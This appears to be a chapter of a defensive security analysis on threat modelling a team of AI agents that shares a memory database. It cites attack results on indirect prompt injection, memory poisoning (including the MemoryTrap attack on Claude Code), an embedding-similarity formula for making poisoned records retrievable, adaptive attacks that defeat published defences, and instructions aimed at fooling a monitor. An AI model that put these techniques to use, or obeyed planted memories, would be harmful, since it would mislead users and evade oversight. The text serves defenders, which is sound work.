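| INFA-Guard | Messages from attacking and infected agents | Infection comes from a neighbour, and another agent can take over the attacker's job | A record infects the writer, and the guard blames the analyst |
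| AcMAS | Abnormal reasoning in any agent whose activations are readable | The defender has the model's activations and clean examples | The attacker shifts the agent's behaviour slowly |
| Message signing | Forged or altered messages | The sender is honest and its key is secret | A compromised researcher signs a false claim |
| Sanitising | Hostile instructions in tool outputs and user input | The classifier recognises the wording | The attacker rewords the text until it passes |
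| Limited tool access | Use of tools outside an agent's role | The attacker's goal needs a forbidden tool | The researcher emails contract prices to a supplier |
| Anomaly detection | Unusual patterns of messages | An attack changes who talks to whom, or how much | A false figure travels in a routine message |
| MAPLE-Guard | Writing, retrieving, promoting and reusing records | The memory manager is intact, feedback is reliable and the attacker is unaware of the guard | A plainly worded lie carries a forged source |
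| Separate namespaces | Direct reading of another agent's records | The database enforces the boundary | The researcher repeats the record in a message |
| AgentSys | Hostile instructions in tool outputs | Return formats leave no room for instructions | A false number fits the format |
| Private knowledge retrieval | A database operator who tailors answers to the question | The stored records are sound, and the servers do not collude | The agent privately retrieves a poisoned record |

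## What a defender should assume about the attacker's access

A defender must decide which limits on the attacker's access are safe to rely on. Assuming too little access leaves real attacks uncovered, but assuming too much makes every design look hopeless. For a team of agents that reads outside content and shares a vector database, six assumptions seem reasonable, though each faces a serious objection.

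### 1. Any agent that reads outside content may be the compromised one

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Mostafavi, 2026), a survey of agent security, correctly identifies the inputs to worry about: web pages, emails, database records and messages from other agents. It overstates the danger when it concludes that any of these can act as code, since agents ignore many hostile instructions.

*Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (2026) tried four kinds of indirect prompt injection on an agent built on Qwen-2.5-14B, a small, older model. All four worked, and in about 66% of samples the agent complied without hesitation. Larger models are vulnerable too. *Hidden in Memory* tested whether a hostile document could make an assistant save a false memory about its user. When the memory concerned the user's preferences or the assistant's behaviour, the attack succeeded 99.8% of the time on GPT-5.5 and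 64.2% on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Critics could argue that choosing the model carefully makes this assumption unnecessary. When the false memory was meant to change the assistant's later actions, Sonnet saved it in only 6.5% of cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) also cites a large agent red-teaming competition in which attacks transferred poorly between open and frontier models, although no model family was immune.

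An agent that reads many documents can still be at risk even if the attack success rate per document is low. If an attacker had 20 independent chances at 6.5% each, at least one would succeed about 74% of the time. The true figure could be lower, because a model that refuses one hostile document may refuse similar ones. The rate also depends on the software around the model. GPT-5.5 saved fewer false memories in setups modelled on Claude's and Gemini's, so a model's good result in one product may not carry over to another.

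A defender should therefore look for exposed agents by listing what each agent reads rather than going by its job title. In the supplier team, the researcher is the obvious candidate because it reads websites. If the firm later lets the reviewer open contracts from suppliers, the reviewer becomes a candidate too.

### 2. The attacker holds every permission of that agent

The supplier team's researcher can search and write to the shared database, message the analyst, read current contracts and email suppliers. The defender should assume that the attacker can do all of this, in any order. This means planning for grade 4 of the grades of control used earlier, even if the attacker starts at grade 1 with an edited web page.

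It is easy to overlook how read access helps an attacker. A compromised research agent can search the database for delivery times, see how the genuine records are worded, and write a false one to compete with them. *OMNI-LEAK* (2026), a study of data leaks in agent teams run by an orchestrator, notes that a compromised model can get past input filters by changing the logic of a database query. Limits that the database itself enforces are safer than such filters.

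The main weakness of this assumption is that it equates partial influence with complete control. A hostile page may lead the researcher agent to favour one supplier but fail to make it email a contract. Yang and colleagues' agents ignored most of the poisoned text they retrieved, unless the attacker had optimised its wording.

The assumption exaggerates a typical attack, but it lets the defender plan around the researcher agent's permissions, which form a fixed list that someone can check. The agent's chance of obeying a hostile instruction is harder to plan around because it changes with every new model and every rewording.

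An action that needs a person's approval should be treated separately, because the attacker can only request it. Approval may still be a weak barrier. Nguyen and colleagues describe an approval screen that shows "Update customer record" when the agent is about to change a live database directly. They also warn that a five-agent job can turn one decision into five requests, which encourages people to approve everything. They present these as risks and do not measure how often they occur.

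### 3. The attacker can guess which records agents will retrieve

Keeping the retrieval system secret gives little protection if an attacker can predict what agents will ask. The attacker in *Hidden in Memory* cannot see the stored memories, the retrieval method or any later conversation. They write a list of n likely questions, q_1 to q_n, and can then look for the wording m of the false memory that maximises

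(1/n) × [cos(E(m), E(q_1)) + … + cos(E(m), E(q_n))]

where E is any embedding model the attacker has to hand. This is the average similarity between the memory and the expected questions. A language model proposes new wordings, and a second check rejects any that change the meaning.

In the tests, assistants retrieved the false memory in 90% to 98% of later sessions on related subjects and 3% to 18% of sessions on unrelated subjects. A separate language model chose which memories to supply, so the attack did not depend on matching a particular embedding model. Ahn and Chang's insider similarly judged relevance from the task text alone.

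Unrelated tasks can still matter because there are so many of them. Suppose 2 of every 100 tasks concern the attacker's subject. For tasks that required Kimi-K2.6 to act, the retrieval rates were 95% for related tasks and 18% for unrelated ones. Once the memory was in context, it affected behaviour in 82% and 12% of cases. The expected number of affected tasks is

2 × 0.95 × 0.82 + 98 × 0.18 × 0.12 = 1.6 + 2.1 = 3.7

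so more than half would be tasks that have nothing to do with the attacker's subject.

These rates come from assistants with one user's memories, and a large shared database would probably be harder to attack. In large document collections, Chang and colleagues' planted text reached the top results only after they had prepared it with the right embedding model.

The defender should therefore assume that the attacker can guess the subject and probably the embedding model, but not the exact question. For the supplier team, delivery times and prices are easy subjects to guess. Several verified records on each subject would protect the team better than keeping its search method secret.

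### 4. Planted records outlast the agent's removal

The notes Ahn and Chang planted still worked after the attacker had gone. A flaw in a commercial product shows that an attacker can leave behind much more than notes.

Cisco found a way to take control of the memory of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The attack, which its discoverers named MemoryTrap, had three steps:

1. The user asked the agent to set up a software project from an untrusted source. The agent offered to install the packages the project needed, the user approved, and the installation ran the attacker's code.
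2. The code overwrote the memory files of every project on the computer. It also changed a global setting so that the attacker's text entered the agent's context before every prompt.
3. The code changed the user's command-line settings so that the agent's automatic memory came back on at every launch, even if the user had turned it off.

The version of Claude Code that Cisco tested loaded the first 200 lines of the memory files into the system prompt. In a demonstration, the poisoned agent advised the user to keep a secret key in the project's shared source code and gave no warning. The attack survived new sessions and restarts, and deleting the memory files would have left the other two changes in place. Anthropic has since removed users' memories from the system prompt in Claude Code 2.1.50.

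MemoryTrap involved one agent and no vector database. Its code also ran on the user's computer, which gave the attacker much more control than a poisoned document would. It is therefore better evidence of how long an attack can last than of how easily one can start.

Searching the store for poisoned records may not solve the problem. *MemMorph* (2026) used false records of past work to make agents choose the wrong tools. The best of three defences, a language model that looked for suspicious entries, cut the attack's success rate by 23.7 percentage points, but it still worked on more than half of the tasks. *MemPoison* (2026) found that some attacks were harder to detect because the records did harm only when an agent retrieved them together or when a particular trigger appeared. Checking records one at a time could miss both kinds.

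Some attacks on memory are easier to stop than their results suggest. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises an earlier attack, Zombie Agents, for requiring the agent to store the same text hundreds of times. A database that removes duplicates would stop it. But removing duplicates would not stop every attack, because the one in Yang and colleagues' tests needed only one exposure.

An expiry date is more dependable because it removes even records that nobody has recognised as false. Deleting unverified records after seven days would cut the 48 exposures in the earlier illustration to about 11. Genuine delivery times would also expire unless someone verified them. Any summary the analyst wrote from the false record would need to keep that record's expiry date, or the false claim would get a later one.

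### 5. The attacker may know the defence

Security engineers usually assume that an attacker knows how a system works and lacks only its secret keys. Many tests of language-model defences instead use a fixed set of old attacks, which can make a defence look stronger than it is. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences repeatedly, using the results of each attempt to improve the next. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

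| Defence | How it works | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Uses markers to separate trusted text from untrusted text | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist injected instructions | 2% | 96% |

PIGuard, the detector that did better than MAPLE-Guard against tool attacks in Xiong and colleagues' tests, was somewhat more resistant. The adaptive attack still succeeded against it 71% of the time.

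Human attackers did even better than the automated search. The researchers held a competition with more than 500 participants, who collectively broke every defence on a selected set of tests. The automated search succeeded in 69% of those tests.

Real attackers would often have fewer advantages than these researchers. The automated attack on the detectors received a confidence score after every attempt and could use a great deal of computing power. An attacker who edits a supplier's web page may never learn whether the researcher agent read it.

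Results for a defence called MELON suggest that detailed knowledge of a defence helps an attacker but is not essential. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls. A search for hostile text that could defeat MELON succeeded 76% of the time without any knowledge of the defence. Full knowledge raised this to 95%, because the search could then find text that did not trigger the same calls in the second run.

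Newer evidence is more mixed. In *Hidden in Memory*, an optimised system prompt reduced the share of false memories saved by Kimi-K2.6 to 6.2%, but an attack adapted to that prompt raised it to 64.6%. The adapted attack never succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. A strict form of spotlighting also remained effective on Kimi, where 4.8% of the original attacks and 3.2% of the adapted ones succeeded.

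*BlindGuard* (2025), a guard for agent teams, also withstood an adaptive attack that its own designers wrote. The attack told the compromised agent to imitate the reasoning behind the right answer while arguing for the wrong one.

These results show that an adaptive attack can fail, but they are weaker evidence of safety than they look. BlindGuard was tested against one simple strategy by its own developers, who may not be the best people to break it. The strict spotlighting result could reflect better models and a stronger defence, or a weaker search for attacks than the one Nasr and colleagues used.

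An attacker who understands a defence can also use it to harm the system it protects. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) reports an attack on a defence that writes new rules for itself after each incident. The attacker let the defence observe a real attack, and the rule it wrote in response caused a lasting loss of service. The rule could still block the original attack, so a test using only that attack would have shown the defence working.

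The supplier team should therefore expect less protection from MAPLE-Guard than its published results suggest, because the default attacker in those results is unaware of the guard. Simple detectors are still worth having because, as Nasr and colleagues note, they can stop crude and opportunistic attacks, which may be most of what a small firm faces.

### 6. The defender must verify intended isolation

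As with a shared API key, separate stores do not isolate agents if one account can open all of them. MemoryTrap crossed two boundaries a user might have relied on. Code from one project changed the memory of all the others, and memory did not stay off after the user turned it off.

Anthropic disputes that a security boundary failed. Cisco reports Anthropic's view that the user's account on the machine is fully trusted, that programs running under that account may change settings and memories, and that users are responsible for checking the software they install. This is a reasonable position for a tool that acts on a user's behalf, and it means a defender needs to know which boundaries a product's supplier promises to enforce.

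Claims that an attack crosses boundaries also need checking. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, Cisco researcher Idan Habler warns that a poisoned memory might pass to another user's conversation or to a subagent, a helper that an agent starts for a background job. Cisco demonstrated the attack spreading between one user's sessions and projects. Cisco's account mentions the spread of bad practices to colleagues only as a danger.

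*Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* reports that several defences made agents more likely to follow injected instructions, apparently by distracting the model. A team that installs a defence and assumes it works could therefore be worse off than without it.

Testing every boundary would be expensive, and testers find only the gaps they look for. A firm can test only the boundaries its threat model relies on, then repeat the tests when it changes an agent, a permission or a database setting.

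### What a defender can leave out of the model

A threat model that excludes nothing is too broad to guide a design. When one agent in a team is compromised, the defender can reasonably exclude four things, but each exclusion leaves some attacks uncovered.

| Exclusion | When it is reasonable | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Other agents' private stores | The database enforces separate access, and someone checks every record before promotion | Nobody looks for poison in a private store if the boundary fails |
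| The base model's weights | The attacker can supply only text, and the firm trusts the model's supplier | A hidden flaw in the model could affect all six agents and survive any cleaning of memory |
| The database host | No agent can run code there or obtain an administrator's credentials | An attacker who reaches the host can forge provenance, alter logs and restore deleted records |
| The monitor | It runs under a separate account that no agent can change | An attacker who misleads it can make an attack look like normal work |

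It is risky for a defender to assume that the attacker can't reach the host when agents install software or open untrusted projects. Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026), of the security firm Check Point, found flaws in Claude Code that let a project's configuration files run commands on the user's computer and steal the keys used to reach Anthropic's service. Anthropic fixed the flaws before Check Point published them. In the supplier team, the coder is the most likely route to the host because it runs calculations.

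A monitor on a separate account can still be vulnerable if it reads text that the attacker wrote. *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (2026) describes a monitor that keeps its own memory of what the user wants and uses a language model to judge the agent's actions. Attackers who knew the design misled an untrained version by addressing instructions to the monitor itself. That version had stopped the original attacks mainly by refusing almost everything. Fixed rules, such as a ban on emailing contract files, give an attacker fewer ways to manipulate the decision.

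The easiest assumption to justify is that the attacker cannot change the base model's weights, because one compromised agent normally has no access to them. But models can also be attacked through training. Chu cites NeuroStrike, an attack on individual neurons that survives the usual safety training. A firm that downloads a model from an unfamiliar publisher should consider that risk separately.

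### Whether strong assumptions condemn every useful system

Together, the six assumptions seem to rule out most useful teams. A research agent has to read outside content, and its findings are of little use unless it can share them. Blocking every path an attacker might take would leave six agents that could not work together.

The assumptions do not require the designer to block every path, though. They describe what an attacker might do, and the firm can decide how much protection each task deserves according to the harm a successful attack would cause. The supplier team could use three tiers:

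- **Low harm.** For background reading about a market, the agents can use unverified records, as long as the briefing names the sources.
- **Moderate harm.** For a shortlist of suppliers, the reviewer must confirm each delivery time and price from a second source.
- **High harm.** For a large contract, the agents may use only verified records, and a person must check the decisive figures and approve the result.

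In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the security company Conscia, recommends that a person approve irreversible actions such as payments and contracts, so that one poisoned memory alone cannot trigger them.

A shared database makes tiers harder to maintain, because records move between tasks. The researcher might save a delivery time during background reading, and the writer might retrieve it a month later for a briefing on a large contract. The firm has to apply the strict rule whenever an agent retrieves a record for a high-harm task, even if a looser rule applied when another agent saved it.

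### Laboratory results and the field

Most of the high success rates for memory poisoning come from experiments, often under conditions that help the attacker, as Sunil and colleagues showed when they re-tested MINJA. In a survey of papers up to April 2026, Chu found no benchmark that tested attacks lasting across sessions. MPBench and MemoryDojo now test these attacks, but in simulated work.

The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from marketing. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found that 31 companies had used 50 distinct prompts to try to plant lasting recommendations. The companies put "Summarize with AI" buttons on their pages or in emails. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prewritten request to give a summary and remember the company as a trusted source. Free software made the buttons easy to add.

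All 31 were real businesses, in fields such as finance, health and legal services, and one was a security vendor. They had the same motive as the supplier who wants a favourable briefing, so the attacker in the running example need not be a criminal gang or foreign intelligence service.

However, Microsoft counted attempts and does not report how many succeeded. The results varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases its researchers could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour. The attempts also targeted personal assistants and needed a user to click. They show that companies are willing to poison an assistant's memory, but provide little evidence of how well the method would work on a team of agents.

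Kasabji thinks memory poisoning is mainly something researchers demonstrate, which gives firms time to prepare. This fits Microsoft's findings if most real attempts are still crude advertising. But a lack of known attacks is weak reassurance, because a poisoned record may do nothing for months and then cause what looks like an honest mistake.

### Official guidance

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, includes "Memory & Context Poisoning" as entry ASI06 in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications. OWASP's article *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* uses MemoryTrap to illustrate the entry. Its author helps lead work on ASI06 and took part in Cisco's research, so the article is not independent confirmation of the flaw. The article recommends that developers examine stored memory as carefully as passwords and execution paths.

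In March 2026, Nguyen and colleagues scored 16 security frameworks against 193 threats to multi-agent systems. OWASP's agentic guidance had the highest coverage, at 65.3%. Coverage was weakest for problems caused by agents behaving differently from run to run (an average of 1.231 on a three-point scale) and for data leakage (1.340).

The 65.3% figure is probably an average score divided by the maximum of 3. If it meant that OWASP's guidance fully covered 65.3% of the threats, it would contradict the paper's statement that no framework covers a majority of any category. If the lowest score is 1, as the reported averages suggest, a framework that addressed nothing would still receive 33%. The threats also come from the catalogue that a language model drafted. The ranking may help a firm choose which guidance to read first, but a high score does not show that following the guidance stops attacks.

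### A threat model for the supplier team

The following threat model covers briefings that could decide a large contract.

The attacker wants the briefing to recommend supplier A even if the evidence does not support it. They would also like to see competitors' contract prices.

**Entry point.** The attacker controls text on supplier A's website. The researcher reads it and becomes the one compromised agent.

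The attacker can use all the researcher's permissions: searching and writing to the shared database, messaging the analyst, reading contracts and emailing suppliers. They cannot directly use any other agent's permissions.

The attacker can guess that agents will ask about delivery times and prices, knows which embedding models are common, and may know how the team's defences work. The attacker does not know the database's contents at the start but can learn them through the researcher.

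The firm replaces the researcher five days after the compromise, but the web page stays hostile for two weeks, and any record the researcher wrote lasts 30 days unless someone deletes it. On the earlier illustrative figures, finding and deleting the record on day five would reduce its exposures from 48 to 8.

The attacker cannot reach other agents' private stores, the base model's weights, the database host or the monitor. The firm tests each of these boundaries before relying on it.

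Each part of the threat model should be testable in a way that could show it is wrong. The firm should run the tests on a copy of the system, using harmless marked records, and decide in advance what counts as a pass.

| Assumption | Test that would refute it |
|---|---|
| A false briefing would benefit the attacker | The firm reviews past contracts and finds that buyers never relied on a briefing to choose a supplier |
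| The researcher reads text that outsiders control | A month of complete input logs contains only text written by the firm's own staff |
| The attacker gains all the researcher's permissions | A tester using the researcher's credentials tries every listed action, and the system refuses some of them |
| An outsider can predict what agents will retrieve | Someone who has seen only public information writes 20 records, and they reach the top three for fewer than 1% of last month's questions on their subjects |
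| Knowledge of the defence helps the attacker | Skilled testers who have its full design do no better than equally skilled testers who have not |
| Records outlast the researcher | After the usual clean-up and the restoration of a backup, no agent can retrieve the marked record or any summary based on it |
| Isolation may fail | Testers try to cross each boundary from the researcher's account, including through shared keys and promoted records, and every attempt fails |
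| The four exclusions are safe | The same testers reach one of the excluded parts, which means that it belongs in the model |

If 300 independent test attempts to cross a boundary all fail, the true success rate for attempts of that kind could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. A different kind of attempt might succeed more often. The result also applies only to the system as tested. If the coder were given permission to write to the database, for example, the defender would need to test the rights and isolation assumptions again.
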